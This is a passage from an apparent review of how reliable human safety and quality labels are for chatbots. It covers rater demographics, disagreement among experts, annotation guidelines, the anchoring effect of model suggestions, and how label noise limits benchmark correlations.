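Black and white raters disagreed sharply about some conversations. In one, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of Black raters and 36% of white raters called this conversation unsafe. Among these 48 raters, race explains about 11% of the variance in labels, and knowing a rater's race raises the accuracy of the best guess at their label from 52% to 67%. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably much larger than usual.

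Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, analyzed all 350 conversations together. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha for pairs of raters within each group and a matching statistic for pairs with one rater inside the group and one outside. To test whether a group's figures were unusual, they kept every rater's labels but shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times. This permutation test accounts for small groups and for the relatedness of each rater's 350 labels.

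| Raters | Number | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latine | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 |
| Black | 23 | 0.193 | 0.181 |
| Multiracial | 13 | 0.153 | 0.168 |
| Asian | 21 | 0.145 | 0.166 |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 |

Agreement was low in every group. Across the five racial groups, it averaged 0.170 among members and 0.173 between members and outsiders, so on the whole, raters agreed no better with people of their own race than with others. Latine raters were the only racial group with a significantly high ratio of inside to outside agreement, and no age or gender group had one. Some combinations of race and gender stood out more. White men agreed with one another unusually often, partly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe".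 Asian women agreed more with outsiders than with one another, which suggests that the category groups people with little in common. But in a group of only nine people, one unusual rater can affect the result considerably, because that rater is in 8 of the 36 pairs.

Prabhakaran and colleagues found clearer group patterns in D3, in which 4,309 people from eight world regions rated the offensiveness of social media posts. Agreement averaged about 0.124 within regions and 0.105 across them. With so many raters, several regional differences were statistically significant, but agreement was low even among people from the same region. The very high ratio for people who identified as neither men nor women, 2.17, needs caution because there were only 41 of them and each rater saw a batch of about 35 of the 4,554 posts. If they were spread evenly across batches, only about six pairs of them rated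 the same posts.

Homan and colleagues fitted a multilevel model, with separate terms for raters and conversations, to a larger set of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. They found no clear differences between most racial groups based on race alone, but some differences depended on gender. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call conversations unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Older raters were also less likely to call conversations unsafe, according to the model's coefficients, although one passage in the paper gives the opposite result.

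If background explained much of why some raters are stricter than others, adding it to the model should reduce the unexplained variation between raters. When demographics are added, Homan and colleagues' estimates of this variation, converted to variances, fall by about 8% in one pair of models and rise slightly in another. The comparison is rough because the models with demographics appear to leave out 44 raters who didn't report their race. By another of their measures, demographics and the phase of data collection together account for 28% of the variance. That is hard to reconcile with the other estimates, so it's unclear from these models how much background explains.

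### Does background matter more on ambiguous items?

One might expect people to fall back on their own experience when an item is unclear. A multilevel model can test this if it includes a group-by-item term:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i + b_j + c_g + d_{gi}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that rater $j$, who belongs to group $g$, calls item $i$ harmful. The item's general harmfulness is $a_i$, the rater's own severity is $b_j$, and $c_g$ is the group's general tendency to call items harmful. The last term, $d_{gi}$, is the group's particular view of that item. If background matters more on ambiguous items, $d_{gi}$ will vary more among them than among clear ones. A researcher can also check whether the gap between within-group and cross-group agreement is larger for ambiguous items than for clear ones.

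In either test, the measure of ambiguity should come from other people, because one based on these same raters' disagreement would be circular, like Chew and colleagues'. Percentages can also mislead, so the model uses log-odds. A group that is stricter by 0.5 on the log-odds scale will label an item "harmful" 62% of the time when others do so 50% of the time, but only 97% of the time when others do so 95% of the time. The gap looks six times as large on the divisive item, although the group's tendency is the same on both.

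Homan and colleagues ran a related test using experts' ratings of how harmful each conversation was, instead of a measure of ambiguity. Indigenous raters were the only group whose response to severity clearly differed from that of white raters. Their estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose 33 percentage points, from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for white raters. However, only ten raters were Indigenous, and an extreme conversation may not be ambiguous.

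The same model has terms that compare conversations experts had called "debatable" or "moderate" with those at the two ends of the severity scale. These terms come closer to testing ambiguity, and no racial group differed clearly from white raters on them. This is weak evidence against background playing a special role in borderline conversations, because many of the estimates are imprecise and a moderately harmful conversation isn't necessarily ambiguous.

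### Beliefs and offensive language

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 short posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people. Raters' offensiveness scores for these five correlated at −0.51 with a scale of racist beliefs, at 0.45 with the belief that hate speech does harm, and at −0.37 with conservative politics. Black raters gave them an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters gave 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. The gap between women and men was 0.32 standard deviations.

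Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it accounts for. The racist-beliefs scale accounts for about 26% of the variance in people's average scores. Race accounts for about 1%, partly because 85% of the sample was white, but with groups of equal size it would still be about 2%. When Sap and colleagues asked how racist the posts were, the beliefs scale was more strongly related to the answers (−0.57) and race had no significant effect.

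Part of the link between raters' beliefs and their labels is nearly circular. The scale measures, among other things, whether someone denies that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts says that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal. Someone who agrees with the post is unlikely to call it offensive. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Raters with more racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings, but they tended to rate posts in African American English as more toxic. These raters were therefore not simply lenient. A model that adjusts only for raters' general strictness, which explained 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench's labels, would not capture this pattern.

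*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 labels from 1,484 people recruited through Prolific to match the US population in age, sex and race. In one task, 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were on a 5-point scale, and alpha was 0.29. Black participants rated the same comment about 0.29 points higher than white participants did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated it 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Ratings didn't differ significantly between men and women or between education levels.

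The age difference runs in the opposite direction from the one in Homan and colleagues' chatbot data, so we can't assume that older people are generally stricter. The age estimates are also uncertain. Pei and Jurgens's model has a term for each comment but none for each person, so it treats 50 ratings by one participant as if they came from 50 people. If participants' average scores have a standard deviation of half a point, the standard error for the difference between men and women should be about 0.06, three times the published figure. With this correction, the gap between Black and white participants would probably still be statistically significant, but differences between neighbouring age bands, which have about 25 people each, might not be.

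The number of ratings may explain another of Pei and Jurgens's results. White participants' average scores correlated at 0.66 with the comments' original offensiveness scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants. Pei and Jurgens infer that the original raters were probably white. But in a sample that mirrors the US population, a typical comment gets about six ratings from white participants and one from a Black participant. If one rating has a reliability of 0.29, an average of six has a reliability of 0.71. Correlations are proportional to the square root of reliability, so a Black participant's single rating should correlate with the original scores at about 0.66 × √(0.29/0.71) = 0.42, even if Black and white participants see the comments the same way.

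Groups in POPQUORN also differed on a reading test with right answers. People with graduate degrees scored six percentage points higher than those with only a high-school diploma. Scores also differed by race, which Pei and Jurgens connect with unequal education and economic opportunity. A difference in labels between groups is therefore not enough to show that they differ in values or perspective.

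### Predicting one person's label

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) directly tested the third claim, that a person's group helps to predict their labels. They used 111,780 labels from 5,002 people, who had marked social media comments as toxic or not toxic. Their basic model had a shared part that processed the text and a separate output layer for each person, trained on that person's labels. They then added a layer for each person's group, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they also trained models with people shuffled among the groups.

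The demographic layers made no significant difference. For men, the macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to both labels, was 68.0 without the gender layers, 67.7 with them and 67.6 with shuffled genders. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. Results for the other characteristics were similar.

The basic model had only about 17 training labels per person, so group information should have had plenty of room to help. But the experiment only tested whether demographics add anything to a person's own labels. For a new rater with no labels, which it didn't test, a group average may be better than nothing. Orlikowski and colleagues also expect group information to help more when the content is about the groups in question, as with anti-Black posts. They didn't test combinations of attributes, such as race and gender together. They mention earlier work by Biester and colleagues that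 found no significant gender differences on four labelling tasks.

### Education and profession

In *VISJUDGE-BENCH*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 603 crowd workers score the quality of 3,090 charts and dashboards from 1 to 5, with three workers scoring each one. Workers whose jobs involved data analysis or visualisation differed from their group's average by 0.42 points, compared with 0.49 for other workers. The figure was 0.48 for workers with a bachelor's or master's degree and 0.39 for those with a doctorate. Xie and colleagues describe the differences by profession and education as limited.

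The differences between groups may be even smaller than they look. With three workers per chart, a small group's average often comes from one or two people, whose ratings are bound to be close to it. In both comparisons, smaller groups had lower error. The figures also describe only how consistent each group was, and two equally consistent groups could still prefer different charts. The study did not include the full range of backgrounds, because Xie and colleagues accepted only native English speakers aged 20 to 50 with at least a bachelor's degree.

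A rater's professional role can matter more than these figures suggest. In DICES, safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations, usually by rating a conversation unsafe when the crowd had rated it safe.

### Language, platforms and filters

A difference between groups may come from how researchers recruited the raters. Homan and colleagues recruited in both India and the United States, but their model has no term for country, so their estimates for South Asian raters may partly reflect where people lived or which contractor employed them. In D3, agreement was lowest among raters in the Sinosphere, at 0.087. If many of them read the posts in a second language, some of their disagreement may have come from missed slang or sarcasm rather than different standards.

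The recruitment platform may also affect whether a group difference appears. Sap and colleagues found a gender gap among raters recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, while Pei and Jurgens found none among raters recruited on Prolific. The two studies also used different posts, so the platform may not explain the discrepancy. Still, matching a sample to the population by race doesn't make the Black raters on a platform representative of Black Americans. In *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, Inel, Draws and Aroyo recommend repeating a labelling task at different times and with different pools of raters. A group difference that appears on only one platform is unlikely to come from the background itself.

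Quality filters can also remove the people whose views a study is meant to capture. Homan and colleagues flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, repeatedly gave the same answer, or worked unusually fast or slowly, then checked their answers by hand before removing anyone. Judging from published counts for the 350-conversation part of DICES, filtering removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine raters. More of the men may have been careless, but a rater who sincerely considers nearly every conversation safe can also look like one who clicks "safe" without reading.

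Filtering workers by disagreement alone can remove the wrong people. Suppose 10% of the company's workers belong to a religious minority and call jokes about their faith harmful 80% of the time, while everyone else does so 20% of the time. Members of the minority will disagree with a randomly chosen colleague about 64% of the time, other workers about 36%, and a worker who clicks at random 50%. A filter that removes everyone above 60% would remove the minority and keep the random clickers. Asking the workers to label the jokes again would separate the two groups, because random clickers would contradict themselves 50% of the time and members of the minority only 32%, the same as everyone else.

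Xie and colleagues used a similar rule in VisJudge-Bench for charts whose scores varied widely. If two workers gave similar scores and the third worker's score was more than 1.5 points from both, software suggested dropping it. Scores of 2, 2 and 5 for design style would then average 2 instead of 3. Experts reviewed the software's suggestions and applied this one to about 4% of charts. The third worker may have misread the question, but may also just have liked the design.

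*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, criticises methods that treat dissent as a fault in the rater. It also argues that workers who fear losing pay give the answers they think the client wants. If so, filtering out workers who dissent can also make the remaining workers disagree less.

### Should developers recruit raters by background?

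The case for doing so holds even if demographics explain little of the variance. If panels were drawn from raters with views like those in DICES, a white panel would usually not vote "unsafe" on the lynching conversation, and a Black panel usually would. Adding more white raters would make the white panel's result more certain but no closer to the Black panel's. Homan and colleagues recommend recruiting broadly and recording raters' demographics. If money is short, they recommend having each person judge fewer items so that more people can judge each one. Munir and colleagues give examples where the missing group has relevant experience, such as research in which men's ratings of street safety didn't reflect the risks women perceived.

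The objection is that group averages become stereotypes when people apply them to individuals, an error social scientists call the ecological fallacy. If the company hired one Black rater and treated that person's label on the lynching conversation as the Black view, it would have about a 30% chance of recording the opposite of what most Black raters in DICES said. Munir and colleagues also criticise categories that reduce complex identities to a few boxes. Asian women in DICES, who had low agreement with one another, may be one such category. Another may be Homan and colleagues' "Indigenous" group, which includes Native Hawaiian, Alaska Native and Mexican Indigenous raters.

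This objection is much stronger against predicting people's labels from their demographics than against recruiting a varied panel. A company can recruit broadly to avoid missing a view and still keep each person's own labels, without assuming that anyone speaks for a group. It can also ask raters about beliefs or experience that bear directly on the task. In Sap and colleagues' data, those answers would have explained the ratings far better than race did.

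## Do experts, training or stricter instructions give reliable labels?

Experts usually agree with one another more than crowd workers do, and detailed rules can raise agreement a lot. But experts can disagree badly when they have to interpret a rating scale themselves. Raters can also agree for reasons unrelated to the quality of their labels, such as seeing the same suggestion from a language model.

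### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

Psychiatrists are an obvious choice for judging how a chatbot handles a suicidal user. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The messages ranged from mild to severe and from indirect to direct. The replies came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, with 90 from each.

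The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going over the scales, rating practice examples and discussing where they differed. Each then rated every reply alone, without knowing which model had written it. They scored eight factors from 1 to 5, and every point on each scale had a written description. A 5 was always the best score, so on the two harm factors it meant the least harm.

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | A's average | B's average | C's average |
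|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
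| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

On Cicchetti's bands, the reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings was "poor" on every factor, and the reliability of the average of three was "fair" on six of the eight. Many of the average ratings are close to the top of the scale, and this narrow range may have lowered some of the reliability figures. Everyone who rated the replies attended the calibration session, so the study can't show whether the session helped.

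The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicidal thoughts and self-harm than about replies on ADHD. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of the three scores from their mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 give 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The figure was 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different levels of risk and differ on how directive a chatbot should be in a crisis.

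That is plausible, but the evidence that suicide is a special problem is modest. The psychiatrists disagreed slightly more, at 0.602, about replies that might reinforce hallucinations. Disagreement was 0.137 points higher for suicide than for ADHD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.256. Suicide ranked second out of ten topics for disagreement and ADHD ranked last, with 36 replies on each. Unless Jafari and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, choosing the two topics for their positions in the ranking makes the gap look more certain than it is.

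### Is the disagreement one of principle?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold incompatible but defensible views of good care that neither averaging nor calibration would reconcile. Their main evidence is an interview with each psychiatrist after the ratings. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and C about whether the reply suited the user's culture and circumstances.

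The interviews are most convincing on boundaries. C gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, because a chatbot can't know how isolated or vulnerable a user is. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The scores fit these accounts and are too consistent to come from careless rating. A gave 170 replies a 4 for boundaries, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

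However, the very low ICC for boundaries comes largely from C's scores alone. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, and the ICC depends on scores that rise and fall together from one reply to the next. Suppose A and B had ranked every reply identically and C had given every reply the same score. Judging from the published counts, the variance of A's scores was about 0.49. Only one of the three pairs of psychiatrists would vary together, so the estimated item variance would be a third of that, or 0.165, and the residual variance would also be 0.165. The averages in the table give a rater variance of 0.82. ICC(2,1) would then be

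$$\frac{0.165}{0.165 + 0.82 + 0.165} = 0.14$$

So the ICC would have been "poor" even if two of the three psychiatrists had agreed perfectly on which replies were better.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But a difference in strictness alone can make alpha negative. If psychiatrists A and B gave every reply a 4 and C gave every reply a 2, two of the three pairs of scores for each reply would differ (67%), compared with 44% of pairs drawn at random from all the scores. Alpha would then be 1 − 0.67/0.44, or about −0.5. The ICC for boundaries was slightly above zero, which means the psychiatrists' scores had a weak tendency to rise together.

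The scale may have caused much of the disagreement. It described a 2 as a reply with no disclaimer that oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 as a reply that states the chatbot's role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. Many replies probably fit neither description, because they have no disclaimer but suggest seeing a doctor and don't diagnose anything. C seems to have scored these replies on the missing disclaimer, and A on the suggestion to see a doctor.

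Asking about disclaimers and referrals separately would probably have produced much higher agreement on both. The psychiatrists might still disagree about whether a chatbot must always say that it isn't a professional, but a developer could settle that once with a policy. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging the ratings of 42 psychiatrists would raise the reliability on boundaries to 0.80, but the average would still mix the two meanings of the scale.

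Jafari and colleagues also misread part of C's pattern. They say C saw the replies as both more harmful and less helpful than A and B did, and take this as a sign of a coherent outlook. But C rated the replies as safer than the other two psychiatrists did. C's average harm scores were 4.73 and 4.78, and a 5 meant no foreseeable harm.

With only three psychiatrists, the effect of outlook can't be separated from other differences between individuals. Psychiatrist A may just be a lenient rater. All three described their orientation as biopsychosocial, and A and C both specialise in children and adolescents, so the differences in their scores don't follow obvious differences in training. People can also find principled reasons afterwards for what was only a habit. A better test would recruit several psychiatrists for each outlook and ask them to state it before rating. If outlook matters, psychiatrists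 who share one should agree more with each other than with the rest.

Jafari and colleagues recommend collecting ratings in roughly this way, and they present their study as proof that such disagreement can exist, not as an estimate of how common it is. They also note that no psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so occasion noise is unknown. It could explain much of the disagreement on active listening, where the psychiatrists' average ratings were within 0.40 points of one another but the ICC was only 0.295. The case that the psychiatrists differed on principle is credible for boundaries but much weaker for factors like active listening.

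### Experts and crowds on empathy

Other experts have agreed more closely on a similar subject. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared how experts, crowd workers and language models rated 200 conversations where one person described a problem and another offered support. The study used 21 questions from four published or new rating schemes. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements on a scale as worse than small ones.

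The median kappa between pairs of experts was 0.58. Between the crowd and the median of the three experts, it was 0.33 (the paper's discussion gives 0.20, but its table supports 0.33). A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.60 with the same expert median. This doesn't show that the model was better than an expert, because the median of three experts' scores is less erratic than one expert's score and therefore easier to agree with. The crowd was also compared with the median, but its kappa was still much lower.

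Agreement between experts depended heavily on the question. The median kappa was 0.76 for whether a response explored the other person's experiences and 0.77 for practical advice, both of which raters can judge by looking for a question or a suggestion in the text. The median was only 0.29 for whether a response communicated an understanding of the person's feelings. The experts had little or no training in the schemes, and the same people were reliable on some questions but not on others.

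Crowd workers rated more generously than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. For example, one supporter told a person in difficulty that "we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a personal problem as something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but the others saw it as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, or showing understanding.

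The experts' labels are not necessarily better than the crowd's. In one dataset, the people who had asked for support also rated how the responses made them feel. On six of its nine questions, the crowd's ratings agreed with those people's ratings more closely than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that both the crowd and the support seekers may have inflated their ratings out of politeness. If both did, the kappa between them would be higher, because weighted kappa counts a difference in average scores as disagreement. Correlations ignore such differences, so comparing them would help to show whether the crowd also recognised which responses the seekers found most supportive. Until someone does that, the experts' higher agreement is evidence that they apply a standard consistently, but not that their standard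 matches the experience of being supported.

### Restaurant reviews and repeated practice

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compares labels that different groups of annotators gave to German restaurant reviews. In the easier version of the task, annotators recorded which topics a sentence evaluated, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive, negative or neutral. In the harder version, they also marked the exact words that named the topic. The table gives agreement as F1, which here is twice the number of labels that two annotators share, divided by the total number they gave.

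| Group | Topic and sentiment | With exact words marked |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 87.2 | 72.2 |
| Crowd workers | 79.0 | 32.4 |
| Students | 63.4 | 50.5 |
| Five runs of one language model | 97.2 | 90.2 |

The experts labelled different sentences from the other groups, so the comparison with them is approximate. The students' low figure on the easier version is mostly due to two people who misread the instructions and marked every topic a sentence didn't mention as "neutral". Agreement was about 51 in two of the five batches and 81 to 86 in the others. Donhauser and colleagues added a warning about this mistake to the crowd workers' version. This kind of misunderstanding is easy to correct, but someone who saw only the overall figure might have blamed the subjectivity of the task.

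The experts' results offer some evidence that repeated practice helps. The experts labelled their sentences in five batches, and after each batch they discussed their disagreements and clarified the rules. On the harder version, their agreement rose from 63.3 in the first batch to 77.0 in the last. This rise is consistent with the discussions working, though the later batches may have been easier. The psychiatrists had only one calibration session, before they had seen most of the difficult cases.

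Donhauser and colleagues also trained sentiment models on labels from each group and tested them on the two experts' labels. On the harder version, a fine-tuned Llama model scored 71.5 with training labels from an expert, 69.3 with the students', 66.2 with the language model's and 65.5 with the crowd's. The expert's labels may have done better partly because the training and test labels followed the same updated guidelines. The language model's five runs agreed with one another far more than the students did, but its labels were less useful than theirs for training the Llama model. Five runs of one model will repeat its mistakes, so their agreement measures only the model's consistency.

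### Each rater's own view, or one rule for all

A developer has to decide whether raters should agree before trying to raise agreement. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive instructions, under which each rater gives their own view, from prescriptive instructions, under which every rater applies one stated rule.

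The chatbot company could ask workers, "Do you think the fasting reply is harmful?" This would be a small survey, and a three-to-two split would be a finding about the workers' opinions. The company could instead tell workers to mark any advice on fasting for more than a day as harmful unless the reply recommends medical supervision. A split would then mean that someone had misapplied the rule or that the rule was unclear.

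| | Each rater's own view | One stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the labels record | What these people believe | Whether the item breaks the rule |
| Suitable use | Studying or modelling a range of opinions | Training a system to apply a policy |
| Disagreement suggests | Different beliefs, or mistakes | Mistakes, or gaps in the rule |
| Main difficulty | Recruiting enough of the right people | Writing the rule and deciding whose view it imposes |

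Röttger and colleagues argue that most creators of language datasets don't deliberately choose between asking for raters' own views and imposing a shared rule. Their instructions are too loose to impose a rule, but they treat the labels as if everyone had followed one. Jafari and colleagues' boundaries scale has the same problem, because it looked like a common standard but left each psychiatrist to decide whether a disclaimer was essential.

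Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had them all judge the same 200 Twitter posts. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. They agreed 73.9% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. Another group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered the same question with only a short definition, and agreed 72.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15.

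The mix of labels doesn't explain the improvement, because it was similar in both groups. The published figures imply that the rarer label made up about 20% of labels in the group giving personal views and 17% in the group with detailed guidelines. Telling people to apply criteria is not enough, because the group with the short definition disagreed about as much as the group giving personal views, and on similar posts. They probably filled the gaps in the definition with their own views.

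Kumar and colleagues cite research suggesting that crowd workers tend not to read complicated instructions, but the group with detailed guidelines clearly used them. As with the rule about swear words, the high kappa doesn't show that the guidelines define hate speech well. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in written rules because people can at least inspect and challenge them. They also warn that rules never cover every case and that raters' biases can persist even where the rules are explicit.

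### Rewriting a codebook

A codebook is the set of definitions and rules that coders use to classify texts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested codebooks based on 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all doctoral students, independently classified 100 texts from each study without training or discussion. Their alphas ranged from 0.87 for whether a text was negative campaigning to −0.02 for whether a parliamentary speech was emotive. They agreed on only 53% of the labels for emotive speech, and the codebook for that task didn't settle whether routine parliamentary thanks and praise should count.

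They then rewrote one codebook, which coders used to decide whether advice to US leaders during Cold War crises was mainly about an opponent's politics rather than military matters. The new version had clearer definitions, rules for texts that mixed the two, and examples. When the three coders classified the same texts again, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

This result probably overstates the benefit of the new codebook, because one of the three coders had written it and all three had seen the texts before. Nakamura and colleagues avoided both problems in a second comparison by randomly assigning crowd workers to label the same 20 texts, ten with the original codebook and twelve with the new one. The chance that two workers would disagree about a text was about 42% with the original and 29% with the new one. The workers' agreement with the three coders rose only from 60% to 66%,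 a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small test.

Greater agreement would be worth little if the coders had settled on a different concept from the original researcher's. Nakamura and colleagues checked for this by comparing the coders' labels with those from the original study. With the new codebook, the three coders disagreed with the original labels about as often as they disagreed with one another. If they had settled on a different concept, they would have disagreed with the original labels more often than with one another.

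Some texts remain hard to classify even with a good codebook. For two other studies, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five specialists to classify texts in their own fields. Each study supplied 20 texts, half with the highest agreement among ten language models and half with the lowest. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the high-agreement texts and 60% on the low-agreement texts, not far above the 50% that coin flips would produce. Specialist knowledge seems to have helped little with the borderline texts, though five people are too few to settle the question.

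Language models also agreed with the three coders more than the crowd workers did. On 20 texts from each of the 14 studies, the average alpha with a coder was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd workers, and the models agreed more in 11 of the studies. The coders weren't specialists in most of these subjects, so this doesn't test which labels were correct. But it suggests that difficult texts aren't the only cause of the crowd workers' low agreement. On the texts that were easiest for the language models, the specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time, as did the three coders, while the crowd workers agreed only 60% of the time.

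*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record the guideline they applied to each item as well as the label. These records would make it easier to see which rules need rewriting. If the psychiatrists had kept them, Jafari and colleagues could have seen directly whether A and C were relying on different parts of the boundaries scale.

### When raters see a model's suggestions

A quicker way to raise agreement is to show raters an answer and let them correct it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects labels in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations in which New Yorkers discussed COVID-19 vaccines and local support. Five workers read each excerpt and chose any of 20 labels that applied, such as "Family & Friends", a reason for a vaccination decision. Some worked unaided, and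 others saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested.

The majority of workers chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had picked when they saw no suggestions, but between 81% and 87% when they saw them, depending on how the screen presented them. Workers still followed the suggestions when told they came from AI. The five workers unanimously chose 38% of GPT-4's labels when these were already highlighted, compared with 8% when they worked unaided. Workers who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers but no faster.

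The labels also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. Unaided workers found 4 excerpts in which people based their decisions on data. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19, which made a rare motive look fairly common. GPT-4's average F1 also rose, from 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels to 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

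The suggestions may have improved some labels, since a worker checking an excerpt against 20 possible labels can easily overlook one. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent standard of correctness, so they couldn't tell whether the suggestions were useful reminders or workers simply deferred to them. They repeated the experiment with suggestions from Llama 3.1, and directly comparing the two sets of assisted labels could help distinguish these explanations. If the suggestions mainly helped workers notice what was in the text, the workers who saw GPT-4's labels and those who saw Llama's should have given similar answers.

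However, the increase in agreement is not evidence that the labels are better. Suppose 60% of the company's workers would call the fasting reply harmful if they judged it on their own. Two random workers would then agree 52% of the time. Now suppose a model labels the reply first, and 70% of workers accept whatever it suggests while the rest decide for themselves.

| Model's suggestion | Workers who choose "harmful" | Agreement between two workers |
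|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 52% |
| "Harmful" | 88% | 79% |
| "Not harmful" | 18% | 70% |

Showing workers either of two conflicting suggestions raises their agreement, although at most one suggestion can be right. Agreement is useful as evidence when workers judge independently, and a shared suggestion removes that independence. A company that wants to use suggestions can still have other workers label a random sample without them, and use that sample to measure agreement and test the model.

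Even that sample may be hard to keep independent. Donhauser and colleagues told their students and crowd workers not to use outside help but couldn't rule out that some had used language models. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to discourage the use of such models. If several workers secretly ask the same chatbot, their agreement will rise just as it does when the company shows them its answers.

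## What do unreliable labels do to an AI system's test score?

Unreliable labels lower the score that even a perfect AI system can get, and they shrink the measured gap between better and worse systems. They also weaken the common argument for automated judges that a language model agrees with people more than people agree with each other, because a model can do that without judging any better than one careful person.

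### The ceiling for numerical scores

Suppose the chatbot company builds a system that predicts exactly how harmful a very large number of workers would rate each reply on average. That average is the reply's true score. The company then tests the system against scores from one worker per reply. If the errors in those scores are unrelated to the true scores, the covariance between the predictions and the worker's scores is just the variance of the true scores, $\sigma_T^2$. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

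$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_X} = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X} = \sqrt{r}$$

Here $\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation of the worker's scores and $r$ is the reliability of one worker. Two workers' scores correlate at only $r$, because both sets contain errors.

In Müller and colleagues' study of film recommendations, accuracy ratings had a reliability of 0.30 for one crowd worker and 0.69 for the average of about five. A perfect predictor of the true scores would therefore have a correlation of 0.55 with one worker's ratings and 0.83 with the average. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of reliability, and the last column is for an ordinary sixth worker.

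| Correlation between two workers (reliability of one) | Perfect system and one worker | Perfect system and average of five | Sixth worker and average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

Noise reduces an imperfect system's correlation by the same factor. If the predictions correlate at $c$ with the true scores, they correlate at $c\sqrt{r}$ with one worker's scores. Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{r}$ recovers $c$, which psychologists call correcting for attenuation. An observed correlation of 0.45 with workers whose reliability is 0.30 implies a correlation of 0.82 with the true scores. But the correction depends heavily on the estimate of reliability. If reliability were 0.40, the corrected figure would be 0.71, and if it were 0.20, the figure would be slightly above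 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

### The ceiling for yes-or-no labels

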